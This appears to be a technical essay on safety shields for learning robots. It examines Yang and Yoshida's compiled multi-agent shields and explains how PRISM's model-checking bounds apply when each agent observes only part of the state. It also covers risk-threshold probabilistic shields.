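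The word "can" causes no problem if each joint action has only one outcome, but it is too weak on a slippery floor. In the corridor from the first section, moving both robots to the middle can lead to a safe state because one of them may slip. The formula would therefore admit this joint action, although the robots collide with probability 0.81. A designer would have to leave such actions out of the list of possible transitions. Yang and Yoshida's grid examples do not seem to involve slipping, so the problem should not affect their results.

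### One set of actions per agent

The set Â contains joint actions, but each agent needs its own set of actions. The compiler looks for sets U₁, …, Uₙ such that every combination in U₁ × … × Uₙ belongs to Â. There are usually several solutions, so the compiler takes one with the most combinations and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

This can go wrong in a surprising way. Suppose that A and B stand side by side in an open part of a grid, with A on the left. Each can stay or move in four directions, which makes 25 joint actions. Only two of them put both robots in one cell: A stays while B moves left, or A moves right while B stays. The largest products that avoid both have 16 joint actions, and there are two of them:

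- A may do anything except move right, and B may do anything except move left.
- Each robot may move in any direction, but neither may stay.

Most designers would want the product that stops the robots from moving towards each other. But the product that forbids staying is just as large, so the compiler may pick that one, which would let the robots swap places by driving through each other.

The swap counts as safe because Yang and Yoshida, for simplicity, forbid only vertex conflicts, in which two robots are in the same cell after a move. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) lists the swapping conflict as a separate type and reports that most search-based path-finding research forbids it. The collision rule of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also forbids it. If swaps counted as collisions in the example, the tie would disappear and only the sensible product would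 remain. To detect swaps in PRISM, an analyst must add a variable to the model that records them. A label on robot positions isn't enough, because the positions before and after a swap are both safe.

### The local machines and their failure rule

No agent sees the whole state, so no agent can run the global machine. Each local machine instead tracks the set of global machine states that are still possible given its agent's observations. The set starts with only the global machine's initial state. At each observation, for each state in the set, the local machine finds the environment states that could have produced the observation and collects the global machine's successor states. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the size of the global machine, although a given shield may need only a few.

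The local machine outputs the actions that its agent may take in every one of these possible global states.

In the intersection, the state fail counts as permitting every action, so it imposes no restriction. But if fail is the only possibility left, the local machine outputs ⊥, which is a shield failure.

This rule is optimistic. If fail permitted nothing, an agent that could never rule it out would have a useless shield. But the rule also means that a local shield can keep permitting actions after the team has left the plan, as long as its agent can't tell. The absence of ⊥ therefore doesn't show that the permitted actions are safe.

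The intersection can also be empty when no global state has failed. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) give a small example in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. Two agents each have two actions. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 has no action that is right in both states. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can choose the right action in each state, and the shields work.

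Yang and Yoshida's written rule does not cover an empty intersection. They seem to count it as a failure, because they attribute the failures in their experiments to empty sets of safe actions.

### Two blind agents

The example that Yang and Yoshida follow through the whole pipeline has two agents, A1 and A2, with observation radius R = 0. Both receive the same observation at every step. The process is

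(Sh₁.Sh₂.Sh₃.idle) ∥g fail

where g contains only the starting state and each of the three Sh sets contains only one state. The compiled local shields permit the following:

| Step | A1 may | A2 may |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | move down | stay |
| 2 | move down | move right |
| 3 | stay | move right |
| 4 and later | stay | stay |

One layout that fits this plan is a three-by-three grid with A1 at the top of the middle column and A2 at the left end of the middle row. Their paths cross in the centre, and both would arrive there together if A2 did not wait during the first step.

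The global machine has six states and each local machine has five. After the first step, each local machine's state is consistent with two global states, the one that follows the plan and fail. Since fail imposes no restriction, the output is always the action from the plan.

Yang and Yoshida then analysed the shielded model in PRISM with the agents' policies left open. The lower and upper bounds were 0.000000 for both shield failure and unsafe states. They conclude that the shield ends correctly.

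The conclusion is right, but the example hardly tests the open-policy method. Every set in the table holds a single action, so the agents have no choices to make. The product therefore has one joint action in each state, and the minimum and maximum must be equal. Simulating a single run of a few steps would have given the same information. The result is best read as a check that the compiler turned this plan into two machines that stay synchronized.

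The zero for shield failure is even weaker evidence, because neither local machine has a transition that outputs ⊥, so the result would be zero even if the plan went wrong. Suppose the same two machines run on the three-by-three layout with a slippery floor, where each move fails with probability 0.1. A1 gets stuck in the centre if exactly one of its two moves succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A2 has two attempts to enter the centre and succeeds with probability 0.99. The robots therefore collide with probability 0.18 × 0.99, or about 0.178. PRISM would return 0.178 as both the minimum and the maximum for unsafe states, and 0 for shield failure.

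Yang and Yoshida chose blind agents because, they argue, no shield that relies only on the current observation can handle them. They cite an extended abstract by Melcer and colleagues, *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because two shields that always permit only "stay" need no memory and prevent every collision on such a grid. The claim holds if the agents must also reach their targets, which memory makes possible here. Melcer and colleagues ruled out such shields in one of their own test environments by treating standing still as unsafe.

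### Random robots on crowded grids

Yang and Yoshida's larger experiments use two general-purpose processes in place of a hand-written plan. Safe stands for the set of all safe states:

P₁ = μX.Safe.X

P₂ = μX.(Safe.X ∥o₁ (Safe.X ∥o₂ ( … (Safe.X ∥oₖ fail))))

P₁ and P₂ both require the team to be in a safe state at every step. Each of the guards o₁, …, oₖ in P₂ contains all the states that could produce one possible joint observation. The branches are all the same, but the guards make the compiler compute a separate set of safe joint actions for each one. Under P₁, it has to find joint actions that are safe in all possible states at once.

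If the corridor robots might be in any of the six arrangements without a collision, that requirement allows only (stay, stay), the one joint action that is safe in all six. Even moving in the same direction can cause a collision. If A is in the middle, B is at the right end and both move right, the wall stops B and A runs into B.

The experiments use random instances with two or three robots and a fixed number of obstacles. The robots choose uniformly at random from the actions their shields permit, or from all available actions if they have no shield. Yang and Yoshida report how often robots collided, how often a shield failed and how often all robots reached their targets. They give no PRISM bounds for these instances.

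With a shield, there were no collisions in any setting, and P₁ never failed. The other results are in the table. Its last column is 1 minus P₂'s failures and successes, assuming no run counts as both.

| Grid and robots | R | Collisions, no shield | Reached, P₁ | Failed, P₂ | Reached, P₂ | Neither, P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, two | 2 | 0.727 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.929 | 0.071 |
| 4×4, two | 1 | 0.727 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.094 |
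| 4×4, two | 0 | 0.727 | 0.046 | 0.325 | 0.295 | 0.380 |
| 4×4, three | 2 | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.533 | 0.445 |
| 4×4, three | 1 | 0.969 | 0.006 | 0.414 | 0.256 | 0.330 |
| 3×3, three | 1 | 0.986 | 0.017 | 0.363 | 0.292 | 0.345 |

P₁ had perfect collision and failure rates, but its robots reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs. Two random robots with no shield did so in 27.3%, despite their collisions. As Yang and Yoshida acknowledge, P₁ prevents harm mostly by keeping the robots where they are. An analyst can test for this with the query `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]`. If the result is close to 0, training will not make the shielded team useful.

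The observation radius R hardly affects P₁, which has no guards that could use an observation, but it greatly affects P₂. With two robots, increasing R from 0 to 1 eliminates the failures in the sample and triples the success rate. With three robots on the larger grid, increasing R from 1 to 2 reduces the failure rate from 0.414 to 0.022 and doubles the success rate.

Even so, nearly half of the three-robot runs with R = 2 ended in neither failure nor success. Without a shield, the collision and success rates sum to 1 in every setting, apart from rounding, so those runs apparently continued until the robots collided or succeeded. Some of the shielded robots must have got stuck or run out of time. Yang and Yoshida do not give a time limit.

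### Why the more permissive shield fails

Limited observation is only part of the reason P₂ failed, although Yang and Yoshida attribute the failures to it. The robots always had a safe joint action, since they cannot collide if they all stay where they are. P₁ also never failed in the same settings.

P₂ itself can end in fail only if the team enters an unsafe state or a state that matches none of the guards. The guards cover every joint observation, and no run with P₂ had a collision, so the failures most likely came from empty intersections. In these cases, the compiler gave a robot different sets of actions for two possible states that look the same to it, and the sets had no action in common.

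If so, the designer could prevent these failures without better sensors. If the compiler considered only products in which every robot may stay, "stay" would remain in every intersection, and no shield would fail on these grids. However, the shields would permit fewer moves in some states, and more robots would probably wait forever. Yang and Yoshida name a better way of splitting joint actions as future work. One candidate is the method of Melcer and colleagues, who use a constraint solver to choose the sets for all states together, so that each agent always has at least one action left.

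The success rates of P₂ may also be somewhat too high because the model allows robots to swap cells. A four-by-four grid with nine obstacles has only seven free cells, which leaves room for little more than narrow passages. Two robots that meet head-on in such a passage can drive through each other in the model, but real robots would have to back up.

The lack of PRISM bounds is harder to understand because the grids are so small. Three robots on seven free cells have 343 combinations of positions, which is tiny for a model checker, though the shields' memories increase the number. Results from such small grids also may not hold for realistic maps. Stern and colleagues mention open grids of 8, 16 or 32 cells on a side as common test cases, and some of the maps they describe are a thousand cells wide. Yang and Yoshida say they also evaluated five-by-five grids, but their table has no results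 for that size.

### Robots that learn

A uniformly random policy represents a trained one poorly, so Yang and Yoshida also trained robots with Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it after every step. They used a three-by-three grid with two robots, R = 1 and a random number of obstacles.

They trained four policies:

- one rewarded only for reaching the targets
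- one that also received a penalty for collisions
- one rewarded for reaching the targets while P₁ restricted its actions
- one rewarded for reaching the targets while P₂ restricted its actions

They also took the policy trained only to reach its targets and added a shield afterwards.

Without a shield, both policies collided less often as training went on, and collisions fell faster with the penalty. Neither policy stopped colliding entirely. Adding the penalty also made the policy slightly less likely to reach its targets. With either shield there were no collisions at any point in training, and no shield failures.

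The best results came from combining P₂ with a policy trained to reach its targets. It made little difference whether P₂ was active during training or added afterwards. An engineer who already has a trained policy could therefore add P₂ without retraining it, at least if the result holds beyond a grid of nine cells. Under P₁, trained robots did only slightly better than random ones. This fits the explanation that P₁ leaves robots almost no choice of action, since training can't help a robot that may only stay where it is.

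Yang and Yoshida conclude from these curves that the shields enforce safety under any policy. But the curves cover only a few policies in one setting, and the paper contains no general proof for compiled shields. PRISM could have settled the question for each grid, because a maximum probability of 0 for reaching an unsafe state covers every policy that obeys the shields.

### What a sampled failure rate implies about the maximum

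Even without PRISM, the random runs give some information about the worst case. Let fᵢ be the probability that the shield fails on instance i when the robots choose at random, and let mᵢ be the maximum failure probability over all policies. Choosing at random is one of those policies, so fᵢ ≤ mᵢ. If the average of the fᵢ is 0.325, then mᵢ is at least 0.325 on at least one instance. For three robots with R = 1 on the larger grid, the corresponding bound is 0.414. Both figures are subject to sampling error, whose size is unknown because Yang and Yoshida do not state the number of runs.

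The true maximum may be much higher. Suppose a shield fails only if a robot picks one particular action out of four twice in a row. The shield fails with probability 1/16 if the robot picks uniformly at random, but it fails every time if the robot always picks that action.

A real team could fail as often as these lower bounds indicate, because robots need no information about each other to choose at random. However, a sample without collisions does not give an upper bound on the maximum, since a policy that the experiment never tried might still lead to a collision.

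### What happens after a failure

Yang and Yoshida do not explain what happens in a run after a shield fails, which makes their collision results hard to interpret. With two robots and R = 0, P₂ failed in 32.5% of runs and no robots collided. If a run ends at the first failure, this result means only that no collision happened before that point. If the robots stop and the run continues, it means that stopping was safe in these cases. If they keep moving without a shield, the result would be remarkable, because unshielded robots on these grids collided in 72.7% of runs. It seems more likely that the runs ended or the robots stopped.

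For a real team, the collision probability under this policy could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.325, depending on the fallback. If robots whose shield has failed collided as often as robots that never had one, the probability would be 0.325 × 0.727, or about 0.24.

Stopping, the obvious fallback when a shield fails, isn't always safe with local shields, because the other robots' shields may not allow for it. In the earlier example of two robots side by side, the product lets each move in any direction but lets neither stay. If A's shield fails and A brakes, B doesn't know, and B's shield still permits it to move left, straight into A.

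The same gap affects the PRISM results, because their meaning depends on what the generated model does after ⊥. A quick test is to look for deadlocks, which PRISM repairs by default. According to the PRISM manual chapter *Loading And Building A Model*, the switch `-nofixdl` turns this repair off, so that PRISM stops with an error and lists the deadlocked states. The property `E [ F "deadlock" ]` can also show a path to one of them. If the last step on that path is a shield failure, the model has no fallback, and its collision figures cover only the time before the failure.

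## What the bounds mean when each agent sees only part of the state

The robots in Yang and Yoshida's study act on what they observe, but PRISM's analysis of an ordinary MDP does not account for who can observe what. Its minimum and maximum are taken over complete-information schedulers, which may use the whole global state and history when choosing for any agent. A real team follows a distributed scheduler, with a separate rule for each agent that uses only what that agent can observe. PRISM's bounds hold for real teams too, but they can be far from any value a real team could achieve.

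### Guessing a hidden coin

In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio (2007) illustrate the problem with two men, one who tosses a coin and hides it and another who guesses heads or tails. No matter how the second man chooses, he is right with probability 1/2. But a model checker reports a maximum probability of 1, because one of the schedulers makes him guess heads after heads and tails after tails.

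The same thing can happen with a shield. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lanes is blocked. A robot must enter one of them and cannot see from outside which one is blocked, so its shield permits both. Once the robot is in the blocked lane, the shield cannot guarantee that any action is safe, so the shield fails.

```
mdp

module lanes
  step    : [0..2] init 0;
  blocked : [0..2] init 0;   // 1: left, 2: right
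  lane    : [0..2] init 0;   // 1: left, 2: right
  []      step=0 -> 0.5:(blocked'=1)&(step'=1) + 0.5:(blocked'=2)&(step'=1);
  [left]  step=1 -> (lane'=1)&(step'=2);
  [right] step=1 -> (lane'=2)&(step'=2);
  []      step=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "fail" = step=2 & lane=blocked;
```

For this model, PRISM returns 0 as the minimum probability of shield failure and 1 as the maximum. A scheduler attains the minimum by always picking the free lane, or the maximum by always picking the blocked lane. A real robot enters the left lane with some probability p that cannot depend on the coin. Its probability of failure is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 whatever its policy, so 0.5 is the only value between PRISM's bounds that a real robot can produce.

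Repetition widens the gap between PRISM's bounds and what a real robot can do. Suppose the robot passes twenty such forks, each with its own coin, and harm occurs only if it picks the blocked lane every time. PRISM's maximum is still 1, but every real robot causes harm with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a single wrong lane is enough for harm, PRISM's minimum is still 0, but every real robot causes harm with probability above 0.999999.

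Researchers knew about this effect before anyone built shields for learning agents. *The Verification of Probabilistic Systems Under Memoryless Partial-Information Policies is Hard* (de Alfaro, 1999) describes a telephone network whose model leaves open when a user places calls. The worst-case share of successful calls is 0, however many lines are free on average, because one scheduler places calls only when every line is busy. *On model checking techniques for randomized distributed systems* (Baier, 2010) likewise calls the worst case over all schedulers "often too pessimistic" for systems whose parts have only partial information.

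### Why the bounds still hold for a real team

Let πᵢ be the policy of agent i. For each local history hᵢ, the sequence of observations and actions that agent i has had so far, πᵢ gives a probability distribution over the actions that the agent's shield permits. A global history h of the product determines all the local histories. The rule

σ(h)(a₁, …, aₙ) = π₁(h₁)(a₁) × … × πₙ(hₙ)(aₙ)

is therefore a scheduler of the product. It chooses only joint actions that the product offers, because the product includes every combination of individually permitted actions. Under σ, each event has the same probability as with the real team. Distributed schedulers are thus a subset of the schedulers that PRISM considers, and a minimum over a larger set can only be lower, while a maximum can only be higher. For every event E and every real team,

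Pmin(E) ≤ P(E) ≤ Pmax(E).

*Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (November 2026), a paper about communicating programs, uses similar reasoning. It takes the minimum over all schedulers that meet a fairness condition, and the resulting lower bound applies to every program that follows the protocol.

The proof assumes that the agents observe only what the model contains. Suppose every move in the model fails with probability 0.1, but in reality a tenth of the cells are oily, moves there always fail, and the robots can see the oil. A complete-information scheduler can base its choices on the model's history and current state, but not on whether the next move will fail. The robots can tell when a move will fail, so the actual risk could exceed PRISM's maximum.

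### How to read each bound

For a harmful event, such as a shield failure or an unsafe state, the inclusion leads to four readings:

| PRISM's result | Meaning for a real team |
|---|---|
| Low upper bound | A guarantee: no permitted policy causes the event more often. |
| High upper bound | Inconclusive, until the analyst shows that real agents could follow a scheduler that attains it. |
| Positive lower bound | No permitted policy can avoid this much harm. |
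| Lower bound of zero | No promise: every real team may still cause harm. |

Designers hope for a low upper bound, and such a bound still holds when each agent sees only part of the state. The zeros for Yang and Yoshida's two blind agents are upper bounds like this.

A positive lower bound on the probability of failure is equally reliable. Giving the policies better sensors or a radio link will not bring the probability below that bound while the shields stay the same, so the designer has to change the shields or the environment.

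The lane example shows why a lower bound of zero is so uninformative. It doesn't mean that a well-trained robot could avoid failure, because no amount of training would let the robot see the coin.

When the upper bound is high, the analyst can at least find out how often a team that chooses at random would cause harm. Replacing `mdp` with `dtmc` in the lane model gives 0.5, so the worst case for real robots lies between 0.5 and 1.

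If the upper bound computed with complete information is positive, some team permitted by the shield runs some risk, even when each robot sees only part of the state. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves for a single agent that if any path leads to a target, choosing uniformly among all actions follows that path with positive probability. The argument also applies to shielded teams, because each robot can choose at random from its own permitted set without knowing anything about the others. The actual risk may be as small as one in a million, so complete-information analysis can overstate its size, but the analysis is still correct about whether harm is possible.

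### Agents that collude

PRISM's upper bound also covers agents that work together to cause harm. Some kinds of collusion do not require any agent to see the full state. For example, robots can agree on a plan before they start, and any such plan is a distributed scheduler.

Sharing random numbers doesn't make the worst case worse either. For each value of the shared number, the robots form an ordinary team. Their overall failure probability is the average over these teams, so at least one team fails at least that often.

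Communication can raise the failure probability when one agent sees something another doesn't. Suppose a second robot stands beyond the two lanes and sees which lane is blocked. If it cannot signal to the first robot, the failure probability stays at 0.5. If the two have a secret radio link, they can make the shield fail every time, and PRISM's maximum of 1 is correct. If neither robot sees the block, the radio makes no difference and the probability is 0.5, but PRISM still reports 1.

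Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove a general version of this ordering for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The best expected reward of a team without communication is at most that of a team that pools its observations, which is at most that of agents that see the whole state. To apply the result to harm, an analyst can give a reward of 1 for first reaching an unsafe state and 0 for everything else. The team with the highest expected reward is then the one most likely to reach an unsafe state.

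Covering collusion is useful if some agents are hostile, belong to somebody else or may have a communication channel that the designer doesn't know about. It also protects against hidden common causes. In de Alfaro's example, many people in countries where soccer is popular make calls at half-time, which is when the lines are busy. Their calls coincide with busy lines even though no caller can see that the lines are busy. An analysis restricted to partial information would miss this correlation and be too optimistic. Something similar could happen with the lanes if rain tended to block the left one and also made the robot prefer it.

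The bounds are needlessly pessimistic when the hidden event is truly random and nothing outside the model connects it to the agents' choices. Security analysts may need to combine the two views. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention security protocols with secret keys as a use for partially observable models. The attacker in such a model should be free to do anything but should not know the key, because a scheduler whose choices depend on the key can enter it.

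De Alfaro also suggests a compromise in which the model leaves less of the policy open. If the analyst knows that the robot enters the left lane with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the model can offer two actions, one for each end of this range. Even a complete-information scheduler can then make the shield fail only with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The range still allows for hidden common causes like the rain, as long as they keep the robot's probability of entering the left lane within it. However, the result no longer covers every policy.

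### Could real agents follow the worst case?

PRISM can export the scheduler that attains a maximum, and Giro and Rabe (2012), in *Verification of Partial-Information Probabilistic Systems Using Counterexample-Guided Refinements*, give a test for whether real agents could follow it. The test looks for conflicts, which are pairs of histories that look the same to an agent but after which the scheduler makes that agent act differently. The lane example has a conflict because the robot can't tell which lane is blocked, but the scheduler picks a different lane in each case. If there are no conflicts, a real team can follow the scheduler, and the maximum is exact.

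Comparing states in the exported list is not enough. Two states may look the same now, but the robot may remember an earlier observation that tells them apart, such as a glimpse of the block from the previous junction. Giro and Rabe's algorithm therefore follows two runs side by side, keeps only pairs that have looked the same to the agent throughout, and uses an ordinary graph search to look for a pair that ends in a conflict.

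Some conflicts are harmless. When computing a maximum, Giro and Rabe ignore a conflict if the scheduler can no longer reach the target from one of the two states. They prove that if all conflicts are of this kind, some real team attains the same maximum.

A conflict that does matter still doesn't prove that the bound is too high. PRISM exports only one worst-case scheduler, and another with the same value may be realisable. For example, if both lanes were blocked, the exported scheduler might send the robot left after heads and right after tails. The robot couldn't follow this rule, but it would fail just as often if it always went left.

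### Making agents decide earlier

When a scheduler has a conflict that matters, Giro and Rabe change the model to rule it out and run the model checker again. They explain the idea with a game. In each round, player A tosses a coin and sees the result. Player B then tosses a coin and hides it, and A guesses whether the two coins agree. B wins if A ever guesses wrong.

A guesses wrong with probability 1/2 in every round, so B eventually wins with probability 1. But the minimum probability that B wins over complete-information schedulers is 0, because one of them always makes A guess correctly.

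In the scheduler that achieves this minimum, A's guess after tossing a 0 depends on B's hidden coin. The refinement makes A decide during its own toss what it will guess if the result is 0. B hasn't tossed yet, so this decision cannot depend on B's coin. After a 1, A's guess can still depend on the hidden coin. However, A will eventually toss a 0, and each time it does, its guess is wrong with probability 1/2. One refinement therefore raises the minimum from 0 to the exact answer, 1. Computing the probability that B wins within N rounds would give 1 − 0.5ᴺ, which never reaches 1.

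For a requirement such as "the failure probability is at most 0.1", the full procedure is a loop:

1. Compute the complete-information maximum. If it is at most 0.1, the requirement holds for every real team.
2. Otherwise, export a scheduler that exceeds 0.1 and search it for conflicts. If it has none, a real team can break the requirement.
3. If it has a conflict that matters, add a variable that makes the agent commit to its choice earlier, and return to step 1.

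Giro and Rabe prove that these changes do not alter the probabilities of real teams. A modeller can sometimes make such a change by hand. If the robot in the lane model chooses its lane before the coin toss, PRISM returns 0.5 for both bounds. This reordering is valid because the robot learns nothing between the toss and its choice in the original model.

The prototype, which Giro and Rabe built in PRISM, improved several maxima considerably:

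| System and harmful event | Maximum before | Maximum after | States before | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous messages, 3 members: attacker identifies the sender | 1.00 | 0.40 | 109 | 6,393 |
| The same with 4 members | 1.00 | 0.30 | 237 | 163,634 |
| Fair service for 2 clients: one gets 7 services ahead within 20 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 6,600 | 6,978 |
| Puzzle with 3 prisoners and a light bulb: they lose within 4 steps | 0.44 | 0.30 | 712 | 2,376,731 |
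| The same within 5 steps | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,042 | 5,774,983 |

The first four results are exact. The last run reached its eight-hour limit, so 0.50 is only an upper bound. The original maximum of 1.00 for anonymous messages is useless because a protocol with no anonymity would have the same maximum. But the method can multiply the number of states by several thousand, which would be a serious problem for shielded teams whose product is already large.

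If agents act one at a time, hidden information can also affect who moves next. Giro and D'Argenio (2009), in *On the verification of Probabilistic I/O Automata with unspecified rates*, imagine a program that assigns each employee to one of two meetings by a hidden coin toss. A scheduler with complete information can let technical staff ask for their assignment only when the next one is for the first meeting, which puts nearly all of them together. Giro and D'Argenio prevent this by fixing the order of moves until an agent receives new information. For the fair-service protocol, this gave upper bounds that Giro and Rabe's method later confirmed as exact. Yang and Yoshida's robots all move at the same time, so they do not have this problem.

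Imposing fairness conditions takes less computation and excludes schedulers that, from some point on, never choose an action that keeps being available. In the guessing game, a fair scheduler must sometimes make A guess wrong, so the minimum is 1 without any refinement. But de Alfaro warns that fairness cannot replace partial information when frequencies matter, since a fair scheduler in his telephone network can still place almost all calls when the lines are busy. In the lane example, the robot chooses only once, so fairness does not change the bounds.

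### Why there is no general algorithm

Giro and D'Argenio proved in 2007 that no algorithm can compute the maximum over distributed schedulers for every model, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. Nor can an algorithm always decide whether the maximum is below a given limit, such as 0.01.

The proof needs only one agent with a free choice. This agent chooses letters one after another, and a second component changes its state at random depending on the letter. Because the agent is blind, a deterministic policy for it is an infinite word. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always distinguish a machine that accepts some word with probability close to 1 from one that accepts every word with probability close to 0. An algorithm for distributed schedulers would solve that problem.

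The complete-information problem is easier because one of finitely many memoryless schedulers attains the maximum. A blind agent may need to remember how many steps it has taken, and there is no upper limit on how long its best plan may need to be.

Refinement cannot get around this result. Giro and Rabe prove that with a suitable choice of conflicts, their lower bounds converge to the true minimum over distributed schedulers, although the user cannot tell how close they are. No method can guarantee that upper bounds converge to the true maximum. An analyst can always approach that maximum from below by computing it for longer and longer time limits, so converging upper bounds would give the approximation that Giro and D'Argenio ruled out. This is a problem for shields because a safety claim needs an upper bound on harm.

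Simpler agents make the problem decidable but still hard. De Alfaro considers whether some policy has a positive chance of staying forever in a given set of states, such as the safe states. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time if the policy sees the full state. If the policy sees only part of the state, the problem is NP-complete for policies without memory and EXPTIME-complete for policies with memory.

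De Alfaro's hardness proof turns the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses into an MDP. The MDP repeatedly picks a clause at random, and the policy sets the values without seeing which clause it is. The policy can survive forever only if its values satisfy every clause, so finding a surviving policy means finding such values.

These results concern the hardest models. A team whose runs always end is an important exception. Suppose that under every scheduler, at least a tenth of the runs still in progress end within the next 20 steps. After 66 such periods, or 1,320 steps, fewer than one run in a thousand is still in progress. So the maximum for 1,320 steps is within 0.001 of the maximum without a time limit. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) uses the same kind of argument for a class of models with a single observer.

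To see whether this applies, the analyst can label all final states "end" and compute `Pmin=? [ F "end" ]` in PRISM. If the result is 1, the true maximum can be approximated in principle. The result will be lower if the shields let the robots wait forever, but the analyst can add a limit such as battery life to the model to prevent this.

A time limit makes the problem solvable, but it is still hard. A robot that chooses between two actions at each of five steps and receives one of two observations between steps has 31 possible observation histories, and therefore 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. Two such robots have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of policies. Oliehoek and colleagues recall that the problem for several agents is NEXP-complete even with a fixed number of steps, which makes it provably intractable in general. For a single agent it is PSPACE-complete.

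### Tighter bounds in practice

PRISM can analyse partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which one strategy makes all the choices but sees only part of the state. As PRISM's *Partially Observable Models* explains, the modeller declares which variables or expressions are observable. In the lane model, the first line becomes `pomdp`, and two declarations replace the label:

```
observables step, lane endobservables
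observable "fail" = step=2 & lane=blocked;
```

The minimum and maximum are now both 0.5. The second declaration is needed because PRISM requires the target of a query to be observable. It gives the robot no useful information, because the robot learns of the failure only after it has happened.

PRISM's POMDPs have only one observer, but they can still improve the bounds for a team. The analyst can declare everything that any robot sees as observable, together with the shields' memories, which determine the permitted actions. This gives bounds for a team that pools its observations. By the inclusion argument, these bounds also hold for a team that cannot communicate, and they are never wider than the bounds for complete information. If no robot sees the blocked lane, the maximum falls from 1 to 0.5 even if the robots pool their observations.

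PRISM supports fewer kinds of query for POMDPs than for MDPs, and it computes the probability from only one starting state. Its POMDP results are approximate and come as a lower and an upper bound, so a safety claim should use the upper bound on the maximum probability.

For a single agent that sees only part of the state, *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) introduces upper bounds that are provably tighter than a commonly used one. These bounds take longer to compute but made leading solvers faster overall on many benchmarks.

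*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) handles several agents with separate observations over a fixed number of steps. Its upper bound assumes that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals and have only their own observations in between. The extra information can only help the agents, so the bound is valid. Longer intervals make it tighter but harder to compute. The algorithm also searches for good policies whose choices depend only on recent observations. On a box-pushing benchmark with up to 100 steps, the policies it found came within 1% of the upper bound.

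An analyst could use this method to study a shield by rewarding harm. The upper bound would then limit the harm any real team can cause, and the policy would be a harmful one that a real team could follow. When there is a single observer, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to find such a policy, by learning a small controller from sampled behaviour and checking it with a model checker. If such a controller reaches an unsafe state too often, the designer knows that the high upper bound was not a false alarm and can test repairs against that controller.

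## Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm

On a grid where robots can always stop safely, a designer can reasonably require the maximum probability of harm to be zero. In many settings, no policy achieves this. Könighofer and colleagues mention a drone that cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft behave very irregularly. Sensors and actuators also fail occasionally. A model in which they never fail underestimates the risk, but a shield that must prevent harm even when they fail all the time may have no action left to permit.

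The designer can instead set a threshold ν, such as 0.05, and require that the probability of reaching an unsafe state stay at or below it. This requirement often needs a time limit as well. If every step carries a 0.001 probability of harm whatever the agent does, the probability of harm is 0.63 after 1,000 steps and approaches 1 as the run continues. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the limit to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

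Accepting some risk can also make the agent more useful. In one demonstration, a drone delivers a package among buildings while wind pushes it off course with probability 0.05 in each cell. The shields had a 20-step horizon and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around the buildings. With the other two, it flew between the buildings but kept a little more distance from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

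### Judging each action on its own

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shield that checks each action separately. It calculates the lowest probability of harm that the agent could still achieve after the action and compares it with the lowest probability achievable from the current state. In Heck and colleagues' formalisation, the shield allows an action if the first probability multiplied by δ, a setting between 0 and 1, is at most the second. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may at most double the minimum probability of harm. In tests on Pac-Man and service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

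However, the rule does not limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with an agent that passes through three states, s0, s1 and s2. In s0 and s1 it can choose a safe action or a risky one, which causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. In s2 it has no choice and faces another 0.1 probability of harm.

| Optional risks taken | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
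| None | 0.1 |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the agent may take either optional risk but not both. The local rule cannot express this because in both s0 and s1 the minimum probability of harm is 0.1 and the risky action raises it to 0.19, so any value of δ permits both risks or neither. If δ = 0.5, the shield permits both, since 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095 is below 0.1, and the probability of harm can reach 0.271. If δ = 0.6, it blocks both.

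An agent that has survived the risk in s0 should not be free to take another, because the threshold applies to all runs from the start, including the one-tenth that ended in harm in s0. Resetting the risk count to zero for each survivor would leave those runs out.

Könighofer and colleagues knowingly chose to judge each decision locally, even though their own four-decision example shows the same flaw. A shield that tracks earlier risks avoids this, but they consider such shields hard to compute and often too conservative, because these shields restrict an agent for dangers it has already escaped. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) also point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the 2020 shield can violate safety in practice.

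### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

For Heck and colleagues, a shield is a function that takes the history and the agent's current choice, which may be random, and returns the choice that the agent will carry out. An ideal shield would have two properties:

- Strong safety: every policy, once shielded, reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ν.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield never changes the choices of a policy that already meets the threshold without it.

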